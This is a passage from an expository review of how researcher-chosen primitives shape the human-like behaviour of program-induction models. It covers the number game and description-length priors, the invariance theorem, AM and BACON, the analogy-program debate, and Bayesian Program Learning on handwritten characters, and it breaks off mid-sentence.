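# Hand-Chosen Primitives in Program Induction: How Much of the Human-Likeness Do They Supply?

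## What a hand-chosen language contributes to a learning model

In program induction, a system learns from a handful of examples by searching for a short computer program that fits them. Artificial-intelligence researchers have worked on the idea since the field's earliest days, and cognitive scientists use it as a theory of how people acquire concepts. After seeing one unfamiliar letter, or a few moves of a new game, a person can usually make a reasonable guess about how to continue, and several program-induction models continue in much the same way from equally little data. People can also read what these models learn, so the approach interests those who want AI systems with an inspectable model of the world.

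In most of these models, programs are written in a small language that the researchers designed for the problem, called a domain-specific language (DSL). Its primitives are the terms it doesn't define using simpler ones, such as a pen stroke, "is a multiple of", or "collides with". Together, the primitives determine the model's ontology, the kinds of things and relations it can use to describe the world. A model whose primitives are strokes can only describe a letter as an arrangement of strokes. If it then breaks letters up the way people do, that is partly because the researchers gave it strokes, and may also be partly because of what it learned.

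*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Mitchell (2021), lists among the field's open problems that people have to supply primitives, a grammar for combining them, and usually the probabilities too, for each new kind of task. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical reason for this, which is that without a domain-specific language the programs would be far too long for any search to find in reasonable time. In a small case, one can calculate how much the language contributes.

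### Four numbers and two programs

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum used a guessing game in which a hidden program takes a whole number from 1 to 100 and answers yes or no. The learner sees a few numbers that got a yes and has to judge which others would. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, the eight participants overwhelmingly settled on powers of two, and rated every test number as either almost certain or almost impossible. But the examples also fit other rules, since all four numbers are even and all are below 80.

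A Bayesian learner handles this with two quantities. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate program before seeing any examples. In program induction the prior is higher for shorter programs, and the usual rule is that a program of $L$ bits gets a prior proportional to $2^{-L}$, so that each extra bit halves it. (The rule comes from coding theory. As Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives, the most economical code gives an outcome of probability $p$ a codeword of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so lengths and probabilities are two scales for the same thing.) The likelihood is the probability of seeing these particular examples if the candidate were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

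$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{program}) \times P(\text{program})$$

The candidate "powers of two" covers 6 numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64), and the candidate "even numbers" covers 50. If the examples are random draws from the concept, each has probability 1/6 under the powers program and 1/50 under the even program. Four draws give a likelihood ratio of $(50/6)^4$, which is about 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers, or 12.2 bits. If the concept were only "even numbers", four random draws would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

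The prior depends on the language. Suppose the language has eight operations, all equally likely at every step, so that naming one takes 3 bits. If "is a power of" is one of the eight, the two programs are the same length, their priors are equal, and "powers of two" is favored by the full 4,800 to 1. If the modeler chose another operation in its place, the learner can still express powers of two, but has to build it from multiplication, comparison and a loop, which takes five extra calls. Those calls add 15 bits, which lowers the program's prior by a factor of 32,768. The examples favor it by only 12.2 bits, so "even numbers" is now more probable by about 7 to 1.

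| | Examples 16, 8, 2, 64 | Same, plus 32 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is a power of" is a primitive | powers, 4,800 to 1 | powers, 40,000 to 1 |
| Powers costs 15 bits more | even, 7 to 1 | powers, 1.2 to 1 |
| Chance that 10 belongs, with the primitive | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Chance that 10 belongs, without it | 87% | 45% |

(The percentages assume that these are the only two candidates.)

A fifth example adds another 3.06 bits, barely enough to reverse the preference. Although both learners saw the same numbers and used the same rule, with four examples one gives the human answer and the other is 87% sure that 10 belongs. A learner that faces many tasks could build the operation once, name it and reuse it in shorter programs, which is the idea behind library learning.

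The example also gives the data more influence than many program-induction models do, because its likelihood depends on how many numbers each concept covers. In DreamCoder, when a task consists of inputs and outputs, the likelihood is 1 if the program reproduces the outputs and 0 if it doesn't. Many programs can reproduce the same outputs, and the language alone ranks the ones that do.

Tenenbaum wrote down a list of 5,083 candidate concepts instead of using a programming language. He reported basing them on clusters that earlier work had extracted from people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are. The clusters were of two kinds, numbers with a common mathematical property and runs of neighbouring numbers, and he extended both kinds to 100. If single numbers count as intervals, 5,050 of the candidates are intervals and the other 33 are mathematical properties. Half of the prior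 went to those 33, so "powers of two" started with something like 150 times the prior of an average interval. His model's predictions matched people's ratings well ($R^2$ = 0.91, where 1 is perfect), and two simpler learning rules did worse with the same candidates (0.74 and 0.47). This comparison is good evidence for the Bayesian rule, but it doesn't measure what the list of candidates contributed, because all three models used the same list.

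### Simple in which vocabulary?

The claim that powers of two is a simple concept in itself, and that a language without it is a bad language, faces a standard objection from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who made it in 1955. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before some date, say January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The second seems contrived because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards", so to them "green" would be the predicate whose definition mentions a date.

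*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares the grue speaker's position to programming in a language that has a built-in function $F(x,y) = 17x - y - x^2 + 2xy$ instead of multiplication. One could work in such a language, but ordinary arithmetic would look convoluted in it.

The number game has a concept similar to grue. Tenenbaum mentions "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" as a logically possible candidate that nobody considers. Counting from 2, that concept covers exactly the four examples, so each draw had probability 1/4 under it. The likelihood therefore favours it over plain powers of two by $(6/4)^4$, or about 5 to 1, and only the prior counts against it. Plain powers of two comes out ahead if expressing the two exceptions takes even one additional 3-bit call, but it loses if the language has a primitive for that set of four.

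Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, makes the same point about strings of bits. A Python program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes about six. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different primitive operations, the second program is shorter, so a learner using that machine will expect a one after ten zeros.

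### The invariance theorem, and why the constant matters

There is a mathematical reply to all this, and it is a real theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. That length depends on the language. But suppose two languages U and V are both universal, meaning that each can express any computation at all. Then one can write an interpreter for V in U, and any V program becomes a U program once the interpreter stands in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length $c$. So for every piece of data $x$,

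$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

and the same argument works in the other direction. Description lengths in the two languages never differ by more than a constant, and the constant does not depend on the data. This is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each reached independently in the 1960s.

The constant hardly matters with a million data points, but with four it may outweigh the data. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess, meant as reassurance, that reasonable languages should agree to within hundreds of bits and not tens of thousands. But the four numbers above carried only 12.2 bits, and at 3.06 bits per example, it would take 66 examples to outweigh a difference of 200 bits. The constant is an upper bound, and the actual gap for one concept can be much smaller, because a learner that lacks a single operation can define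 it without writing a whole interpreter. Even so, a gap of 15 bits was enough to outweigh the four numbers. In *LT^2C^2* (2013), Romano, Sigman and Figueira, who work with short sequences that people produce, call the dependence on the language "a fundamental problem" at that scale.

Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the order of choices matters. If two machines are fixed before the data grows, the complexity per symbol ends up the same on both, but if the machines are chosen after the data is fixed, the difference can be arbitrarily large. A modeler who designs a DSL for an existing set of human experiments is in the second position. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) states as a theorem that the choice of description language can overwhelm any finite body of data.

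The theorem also covers only universal languages. Many DSLs are not universal, often on purpose, to keep the search manageable. If a language can't express a concept, the concept's description length is infinite and no amount of data will help a model learn it.

Defenders of universal induction answer that the problem arises only with short sequences. For those, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes putting everything already known in front of the new data, so that the sequence is never short. That may well work, but the learner then needs a large stock of knowledge from somewhere before four examples are enough, and if people wrote that knowledge down, it contains their concepts. The emerald puzzle is listed as unsolved in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), which is otherwise favourable to the approach.

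Neth shows that with enough data, the predictions of ideal learners with different universal languages almost surely converge, although Sterkenburg notes that on some sequences they never do. The ideal learners are uncomputable, however, and Neth's main argument is that the computable approximations anyone could run are not guaranteed to converge. Each approximation gives probability zero to some computable pattern, and two that rule out different patterns may disagree forever.

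Even programs that agree on every prediction can use different terms. One program for powers of two starts at 2 and keeps doubling, while another writes a number in binary and checks that it is even and contains exactly one 1. They give the same answer for all hundred numbers, so no further examples could distinguish them.

### Other ways in for a modeler's concepts

Mitchell describes a system by Depeweg and colleagues that uses hand-chosen primitives to solve visual puzzles known as Bongard problems. Each puzzle shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the task is to find the rule that separates them. The system's grammar had terms such as "triangle", "circle", "inside" and "large", which the researchers chose because they appear in many of the puzzles. The language could not express rules for 61 of Bongard's 100 problems. The system found a compatible rule for 35 of the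 remaining 39.

Concepts can also come with the input, before any learning starts. In the number game, for example, the learner receives integers, not photographs of numerals. Mitchell gives a starker example from outside program induction. Lovett and colleagues' program solved 56 of 60 problems on a standard set of Raven's matrices, a nonverbal intelligence test, but people had already divided the images into objects. Extracting objects from pixels is difficult, so those people had done a substantial part of the task. Neth also notes that the encoding of a problem is a source of language dependence separate from the choice of machine.

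The person who selects the training problems also strongly influences what a model learns. If the model adds a named function whenever a piece of code keeps recurring, a curriculum full of doubling will produce a function for doubling. Human demonstrations shape learning more directly. The best-known model of handwritten characters trained on records of people's pen strokes as well as the finished images, so it did not have to discover that letters consist of strokes or in what order people draw them.

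Last, the choice of primitives affects the search. With eight options at each step there are $8^n$ programs of $n$ calls, so the five extra calls in the number example multiply the search by 32,768 and lower the prior by the same factor. A missing primitive makes a program both less probable and harder to find. Ellis and colleagues observe that most practical systems therefore needed a hand-designed search algorithm as well as a hand-designed DSL. Their own system learns a neural network to guide the search, but they chose its architecture to suit the domain. For drawing tasks, for example, they used a convolutional network, which is suited to images.

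This complicates the obvious experiment, which is to lesion the model by removing or disabling one component and seeing what gets worse. If "object" is both a primitive and a feature of the input format, deleting the primitive may change very little, but that wouldn't mean the model didn't depend on people for its objects.

### Performance, behaviour and concepts

People who call a model human-like can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

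They may mean that it performs well, solving the puzzles or classifying the letters correctly. This is the easiest claim to check and the least informative about concepts. Mitchell warns that accuracy alone can mislead, and cites neural networks that score well on machine-generated Raven-style puzzles, where biases in how the puzzles were made allow shortcuts.

Human-likeness may mean a behavioural match, where the model's answers, errors and productions agree with people's. High ability is not enough to produce this match. A short program can generate the first forty binary digits of π after the point, so a sufficiently powerful learner would count them as simple, but they look random to people. Romano and colleagues built a deliberately weak language from operations such as printing and repeating, so that it would miss regularities people miss. They then asked people to produce random sequences.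 Measured in that language, these sequences were less complex than those from a pseudorandom generator, as one would expect if the language captures some of the patterns people fall into. This is a match with human behaviour, but the researchers chose the operations with human reasoning in mind.

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used Tenenbaum's number data but changed the language, which the original comparison had held fixed. A language model proposed candidate concepts in English, and a prior tuned on human judgments weighted them. With 50 to 100 candidates, the fit to held-out judgments was very close. When Python replaced English, the fit dropped significantly, even with a tuned prior over the Python programs. DreamCoder also fitted less well, even though it started from a DSL made for the number game and had 10,000 candidates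 to choose from. So the vocabulary affects the behavioural match in the same task where Tenenbaum had left the question open. But English is not a neutral replacement, because it is the largest collection of human concepts. When Ellis asked GPT-4 directly whether each number belonged, its answers were decidedly unlike people's. Ellis notes that this does not make them wrong, because the game has no correct answer.

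The most demanding claim is a conceptual match, in which the terms inside the model correspond to concepts people have. This is the claim that matters for reading the model, and a behavioural match does not establish it. The doubling program and the binary program would score the same against any set of human ratings of the numbers from 1 to 100. Telling them apart requires inspecting their terms or testing what each learner can learn easily next. "Powers of three" takes a small change to the doubling program (start at 3 and keep tripling) but a large change to the one that counts binary digits. The reverse is true of "numbers with exactly two 1s in binary", which few people would come up with after seeing 3, 5, 6 and 9.

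## AM and BACON: the first dispute over hand-made representations

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford, started an early dispute over hand-made representations. Lenat (1976) wanted to show that a computer could come up with new mathematical concepts by following rules of thumb. AM isn't program induction in the strict sense, because it has no examples to explain, but its concepts are short programs, and it makes new ones by altering those it already has.

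Lenat gave AM 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory (set, union, equality, deletion), and about 250 rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. He included nothing about proofs or numbers. Each concept is a record with 25 slots, such as "definition" and "examples", and most of the slots start out empty. AM keeps a list of possible tasks, each with a priority and some reasons, and repeatedly takes the one at the top. In principle it can run forever, but in practice it ran for a couple of hours of computing time, according to one of Lenat's footnotes.

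AM reached numbers by way of equality. When it looked for pairs of equal sets it found very few, and a heuristic then recommended weakening the test. Lenat wrote AM in Lisp, a language whose programs are themselves lists, which makes them easy for other programs to edit. A Lisp program also keeps a set as a list, and the usual test for whether two lists are equal is short and calls itself:

```
equal(x, y):        both lists are empty, or
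                    first(x) = first(y) and equal(rest(x), rest(y))

same-length(x, y):  both lists are empty, or
                    same-length(rest(x), rest(y))
```

The second definition is the first with one comparison deleted. It holds for any two lists with the same number of elements, and that test is most of what counting requires.

From there AM turned union into addition and reached multiplication by four separate routes. One of its starting operations, Coalesce, gives both arguments of a function the same value, which turns multiplication into squaring. Inverting multiplication gives the factors of a number. AM used another heuristic to examine the inputs for which a function gives extreme values, and the numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes. AM went on to conjecture that every number factors into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum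 of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It never came close to discovering fractions. Some of its other products were useless, like an operation that checks whether x equals y and then inserts the answer, true or false, into z.

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. This seemed to be the start of major progress, but ten years later *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

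### Why AM worked

The heuristics are part of the explanation. To show how one might collect them, Lenat works backwards from prime numbers, asking what rule of thumb would lead to them from something simpler. The rule about extremes is the first one he gets. So AM arrived at primes partly because somebody who already knew about primes had written that rule. Lenat acknowledged that heuristics are often "merely compiled hindsight". AM's results got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts, which he attributed to a lack of good heuristics for the new ones.

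Lenat's next program, EURISKO, was meant to discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts. At first it mostly failed, and the failure made it clearer to him why AM had succeeded. In *EURISKO* (1983), he describes AM as essentially a program that makes small edits to Lisp code, such as dropping an argument or substituting one function for another. These edits tended to turn one sensible mathematical concept into another because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. Heuristics were large blocks of Lisp code, and the same edits to them almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown took this as a lesson about how much representation matters in forming theories, and asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover.

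Lenat's list of AM's starting concepts supports the diagnosis. He explains several of them by naming their Lisp equivalents, such as the operations that return the first element of a list and everything after it. The list also includes bags, which are like sets but allow repeats. A bag of five identical marks can already represent the number 5, and emptying one bag into another is addition. This doesn't work with sets, because a union drops the repeats. AM still had to find numbers, but they were only a few edits away from its starting concepts, much as "powers of two" was easy for the learner that had the right primitive.

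Lenat's remedy was a new language for heuristics, which spreads each rule over dozens of named slots so that a small edit usually produces another meaningful rule. With it, EURISKO got results in several fields. The journalist George Johnson reports that in 1981 EURISKO won a tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet designed on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat. But Lenat also rebuilt the system that chooses tasks, so the before-and-after comparison is at best suggestive evidence that the new language was responsible for the improvement.

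It is hard to be more exact, partly because of how Lenat reported the work. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, objected that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and treated it as typical of a field that built large programs without stating clearly what theory was in them. Lenat conceded some of the details. The thesis prints 242 heuristics, but the running program had more like 150, because several printed rules could be a single piece of code. This makes it difficult to test the rules by removing them individually, since some don't exist separately in the program. Lenat did try removing and adding concepts, and found that a few, including equality, had a tremendous impact. Even so, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure, because nobody did the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes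 and failures.

### Kepler's third law from two columns

BACON has fewer parts than AM, so it is easier to see what people built into it. Langley introduced it in *BACON* (1977) as a program that discovers simple laws like those of the early physicists. He developed later versions with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Simon and Langley, 1983) presented this work as a way to study discovery itself.

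The input is a table of numbers, and BACON looks for a combination of columns that has the same value in every row. If two columns rise together, it tries dividing one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it tries multiplying them. Its best-known result is Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go round the Sun) is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Here are three planets, using figures from Wolfram (2019), in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*, with distance D in units of the Earth's distance and period P in years:

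| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) both rise from Mercury to Mars, so BACON first divides D by P. The ratio D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That term rises as D/P falls, so in the third step BACON multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

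*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people worked on equivalent data without knowing that it was about planets. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics similar to BACON's. This is decent evidence that BACON searches somewhat as people do, but the participants, like BACON, were given the two columns ready-made.

Nobody can read either column off the sky. An astronomer sees points of light wandering among the stars, from a planet that is itself moving. What one can time fairly directly is the interval S between the moments when the Earth and another planet overtake each other. For an outer planet, as NASA derives in a lesson on Jupiter, the true period P then follows from

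$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{Earth}}} - \frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{S}$$

For an inner planet, the two terms on the left swap places. The derivation assumes that both planets orbit the Sun. Working backwards from the table gives an S of 0.32 years for Mercury, 1.60 for Venus and 2.14 for Mars. If BACON is given these values instead of P, it still starts by dividing, but D/S comes out as 1.22, 0.45 and 0.71. These ratios neither rise nor fall steadily, so the two rules can't be applied any further. If Jupiter is added, even S stops rising steadily, because Jupiter's S is only 1.09 years.

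So whoever prepared the table had already put the Sun at the centre. The distances also depend on that choice, since an Earth-centred system gives different ones. A planet's distance from the Sun changes as it moves along its ellipse, so someone had to decide to use a single average, and someone left out brightness and colour. A later version of BACON could detect and ignore irrelevant variables, but people still supplied the variables.

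The search was not trivial. The physicist Matt Strassler notes that any schoolchild with a calculator can verify Kepler's third law from Copernicus's data, yet Kepler discovered it only in 1618, 75 years after Copernicus's book. Strassler attributes some of the delay to missing mathematics, at a time when one calculation could take an hour or even a day. BACON started with multiplication and division as primitives.

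### The 1992 critique and the reply

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, generalized this kind of complaint, using BACON as one of their examples. Any real situation offers far more information than anyone can use, and a large part of thinking is deciding what matters and how to describe it. Programs like BACON start after people have done that part. The usual defence was that a separate module would eventually supply the descriptions, but Chalmers and his co-authors argued that this can't work even in principle, because the right description depends on what it will be used for.

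Their alternative was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter that solves analogies between strings of letters. Suppose abc changes to abd, and the question is what mrrjjj should change to. Someone who compares mrrjjj with abc may notice that the groups m, rr and jjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, a rising sequence like abc, and answer mrrjjjj. A module that described mrrjjj without having seen abc would have no particular reason to record the lengths.

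Another target was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies between two descriptions, each written as a list of statements. To compare an atom to the solar system, SME first pairs statements that use the same term, such as "the sun attracts the planet" and "the nucleus attracts the electron". It then discards inconsistent pairings, so that the sun can't correspond to both the nucleus and the electron, and prefers matches that form a large connected system. Finally, it carries over what is missing, so if the solar-system description adds that the attraction causes the planet to revolve, SME proposes the same for the electron. But if the modeler had written "pulls" in one description and "attracts" in the other, the first step would not have paired those statements. The critics charged that people had selected the relevant facts in advance and made them ready to use.

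In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) answered that SME's inputs typically include irrelevant and misleading statements, and that some are very large compared with Copycat's. They also pointed out that people don't always write the inputs. Their best example is PHINEAS, a program that learns physical theories by analogy. It starts from a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. A simulator can't explain the changes with the theories PHINEAS already has, because none of them covers heat. PHINEAS then searches its past cases for similar behaviour and finds liquid flowing until two pressures are equal. SME matches pressure to temperature, and PHINEAS proposes a new process, which amounts to heat flow. It then has to work out the details, such as what corresponds to the liquid.

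PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that building a description and using it are inseparable, because its separate modules take turns doing the two jobs and produce a new theory. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about hand-made representations, because the description of the brick already contained temperatures and the simulator's vocabulary of physical processes came from a theory Forbus had developed earlier. Forbus and colleagues say that SME's results depend crucially on the representations it gets. Even the choice between writing "the ball is red" as a property of the ball and as a value of its colour affects the processing. So the critics were right that a successful match shows little about how people come to see an atom and a solar system in terms that match.

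Copycat has the same weakness, though. Burns (1995), in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, notes that it could be criticized because its designers wrote its codelets, the small procedures that do its work, in advance. Building descriptions from simpler input was not a new idea either. According to *The computational modeling of analogy making*, Evans's ANALOGY, the best-known analogy program of the 1960s, already started from low-level descriptions of geometric figures. Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, called the whole dispute a "mistaken fight". The two camps were closer than they sounded on where primitives come from. Copycat can work out that the lengths of the groups matter in mrrjjj only because its designers gave it the concept of length.

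## Handwritten characters: a model given strokes

BACON started from a table of numbers and SME from a list of statements, so people had already done the perceiving for both. Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the best-known program-induction model of handwriting, starts from the pixels of an image. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum gave BPL one image of an unfamiliar letter, and it found a short program that could have drawn the letter. It could then use the program to recognize other drawings of the letter, make new ones, and split the letter into pen strokes.

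The characters came from Omniglot, a dataset the same researchers collected. It has 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. BPL trained on images and recorded pen movements for 964 characters from 30 of the alphabets. In tests on other alphabets, it received only images.

### How BPL draws a letter

BPL contains a procedure for inventing and drawing characters. It first picks how many strokes a character has and how many sub-strokes make up each stroke. A stroke begins when the pen touches the paper and ends when it lifts, and a sub-stroke is the movement between two brief pauses. BPL picks the sub-strokes from a library of common pen movements, with each choice depending on the one before, and gives each a size and an exact curve. Then it chooses where each stroke starts. A stroke can start anywhere, or it can start at the beginning, at the end or partway along an earlier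 stroke. A capital T, for example, could be a horizontal stroke followed by a vertical one that starts partway along the first.

That defines a character. To make one particular drawing of it, BPL adds noise to the curves, as an unsteady hand would, shifts the starting points a little, and stretches or moves the whole figure. Finally it lays ink along the pen's path, which gives each pixel a probability of being black. If $\psi$ is the character, $\theta$ one drawing of it and $I$ the image, the probability of all three together is

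$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\, P(\theta \mid \psi)\, P(I \mid \theta)$$

To explain an image, BPL works backwards from it to programs that could have drawn it. Fast image-processing routines propose ways to break the image into strokes, and a slower search improves the most promising ones and keeps the best five as programs. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits those five programs to it, allowing only the kind of variation it found between people's drawings in training. It then calculates how probable the second image is given the first.

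Lake and colleagues chose the form of every step and fitted the probabilities to the 30 alphabets:

| | Fixed by hand | Learned from the 30 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes and sub-strokes | What counts as one | How many a character has |
| Movements | Each is a smooth curve set by a few control points | The library, and which movement tends to follow which |
| Relations | The four ways a stroke can start | How often each occurs |
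| Variation | Noise in shape, size and position | How much there is |
| Ink | The drawing procedure | How pen paths correspond to pixels |

Nearly everything in the right-hand column depends on the pen recordings. A finished image doesn't show where the pen paused or lifted, so images could contribute only to the last row. Unlike AM and BACON, BPL learned its primitive movements, but it learned them from drawings already divided into strokes.

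### Finding one letter among twenty

In the main test, a person or a model gets one image of a new character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing has a 95% error rate.

| | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| BPL without learning to learn | 11.0% | |
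| BPL with one stroke per character | 14.0% | |
| Siamese network | 8.0% | |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

(Both networks are image classifiers. The Siamese one trained specifically to judge whether two images show the same character.)

BPL made 13 mistakes in the test's 400 trials. With so few mistakes, its lead over people means little. The participants also answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, as Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) note in a progress report, *The Omniglot challenge*.

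The two lesions show that BPL needs more than the ability to draw strokes. In one, the researchers disrupted what BPL had learned from earlier alphabets about how drawings of one character vary. They call this use of earlier alphabets "learning to learn." In the other, they removed compositionality, the building of characters from several parts, by allowing only one stroke per character. That version still draws smooth curves with ink, but it did slightly worse than the convolutional network.

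The runs with five alphabets are probably the best evidence on how much the hand-made structure contributes. With 146 training characters instead of 964, BPL's error rate rose by about one percentage point (three or four more mistakes in 400 trials), while the convolutional network's rose by nine or ten. So BPL needs very little experience once it has its structure. But even the small sets contain about 2,900 recorded drawings, and the networks never got any recordings, so the comparison changes both the model's structure and the kind of data it learns from.

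### What the judges could tell apart

Lake and colleagues also tested whether people could distinguish BPL's drawings from human ones. Judges saw nine human drawings of a new character beside nine by BPL and had to say which set came from the machine. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 3 of 48 judges were reliably better than chance. Disrupting BPL's learning to learn raised judges' accuracy to 80%, and restricting it to one stroke per character raised their accuracy to 65%.

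BPL did less well when judges watched films of characters being drawn. They identified BPL's drawings 59% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers randomized the order and direction of its strokes. So the films show something about how people move a pen, and BPL had learned much of it from the recordings.

Another task was to invent a new character that would fit into a foreign alphabet. About half of the 35 judges could tell BPL's characters from people's, though they disagreed about which looked human. Eight judges were reliably above chance and ten were reliably below it. Those ten also saw a difference but had the labels reversed. The average across all the judges was 49%, which on its own would suggest that they couldn't tell the characters apart.

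These matches are behavioural, but there is also some independent support for a conceptual match. Lake and colleagues cite earlier experiments which suggest that people recognize new characters partly by working out how someone would have written them. Strokes may well be among the concepts people use, but they aren't the only ones. Lake and colleagues point out that BPL does not explicitly represent parallel lines, symmetry or optional parts, such as the bar that some people put through a 7.

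### No lesion replaced the strokes

One lesion limits the number of strokes and the other spoils the learned settings, but both leave the model with strokes. Lake and colleagues' online archive of the judges' tests lists several other versions, including one that draws its strokes in reverse, and all of them use a pen.

One reason is that the library, the relations, the training data, the search and the ink procedure all depend on strokes. Removing strokes would leave nothing to run, so an experimenter would have to write a second model in a different vocabulary.

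One alternative to strokes is a horizontal run of ink, with a starting point and a length, which a program could use to build up an image row by row, as a fax machine does. A T with a crossbar two pixels thick and a stem 18 rows high takes two calls with strokes and 20 with runs. If somebody draws the stem at a slight angle, the stroke program needs one changed end point, but the row program needs a different starting point in most of the 18 rows. And if the row program varies its runs independently, as BPL varies its curves, the stem gets ragged edges instead of leaning. Strokes make it possible to describe the differences between people's drawings briefly, which is much of what a learner needs if it has only one example.

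A fair test would give the row model the same Bayesian method, search time and 30 alphabets as BPL. It would also let the model learn a library of common sequences of runs, so that it could discover "leaning stem" as a unit. The test wouldn't require new recordings, because a computer can read the runs off the images. If the row model then reached about 3% errors and 52% identification, BPL's results would be no evidence that people think in strokes. If it failed, that would show that the strokes contributed to BPL's results.

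Even that failure would be ambiguous, because people with pens made every character in Omniglot, so strokes are both a human concept and the true cause of the images. Testing people and both models on characters that a machine had assembled from rows or tiles could separate the two. If the stroke model made the same mistakes as people on those characters, while the row model got them right, that would be much better evidence that the stroke vocabulary is human-like and not merely correct.

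*PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, includes an experiment with a similar logic, though it doesn't involve program induction. GPT-5.6 Luna drew either by calling drawing tools or by writing SVG, a text format for pictures made of lines, circles and curves. Its drawings scored 0.40 for recognizability with SVG and 0.33 with the tools. So the drawing vocabulary matters somewhat even when the model stays fixed, but people designed both vocabularies, and the model's training data presumably included a lot of SVG.

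### "Controversial but so far necessary"

In their 2019 report on three years of other researchers' work on Omniglot, Lake and colleagues describe BPL's built-in assumptions as "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from so little background experience. Most of that work used neural networks that learn from images alone, and nearly all the progress was on classification.

Some of that progress came from easier tests. Many researchers mixed characters from different alphabets, which made the characters easier to tell apart, and enlarged the training set by counting each rotated character as a new one. Prototypical networks, a well-known method, had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions. When Lake and colleagues retrained the method for the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, and about 30% when it was trained on five alphabets. Another network beat both BPL and people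 on the original test, with an error rate of 1.5%, but it had four times as many character classes to train on and could only classify.

The report refers to three 2017 commentaries on the controversy, all responding to an article in which Lake and others argued for giving machines more human-like starting knowledge. Lake himself has since cited *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, by Botvinick and colleagues, for the point that designing a structured set of hypotheses takes a lot of domain knowledge. The title of Hansen and colleagues' commentary, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, describes a real alternative to BPL, because a learner could bring plenty of knowledge to a new letter and still have acquired all of it from experience. Davis and Marcus's title, *Causal generative models are just a start*, suggests the opposite complaint, that such models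 contain too little. BPL's missing knowledge of symmetry fits that complaint, since a description of how the pen moved isn't an obvious place to record that the two halves of a letter match.

Lake and others answered in *Ingredients of intelligence*. By 2019 they were fairly relaxed about where a model's structure came from. The progress report calls for models with real causal and compositional parts, "whether learned or built in", and invites researchers to assume whatever starting knowledge they think people have. The 2015 paper had already conceded that BPL's causal representations were "prewired" and that a deeper kind of learning might conceivably construct them.

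"So far necessary" is a claim about the models that existed at the time, and the evidence for it is weaker than the error rates suggest because, as the report acknowledges, the neural networks had trained only on images. The report urged researchers to use the pen recordings too, and re-released them in a more convenient format.

### Removing the hand-made parts

Reuben Feinman and Lake then trained three neural models on the pen recordings and compared them in *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020). The most structured one draws a stroke, renders it onto a canvas with a hand-coded procedure, and feeds the canvas to neural networks that determine where the next stroke starts, what shape it has and when to stop. The second also handles strokes as separate units but has no canvas. The third is a plain network that treats the whole character as one long sequence of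 pen movements.

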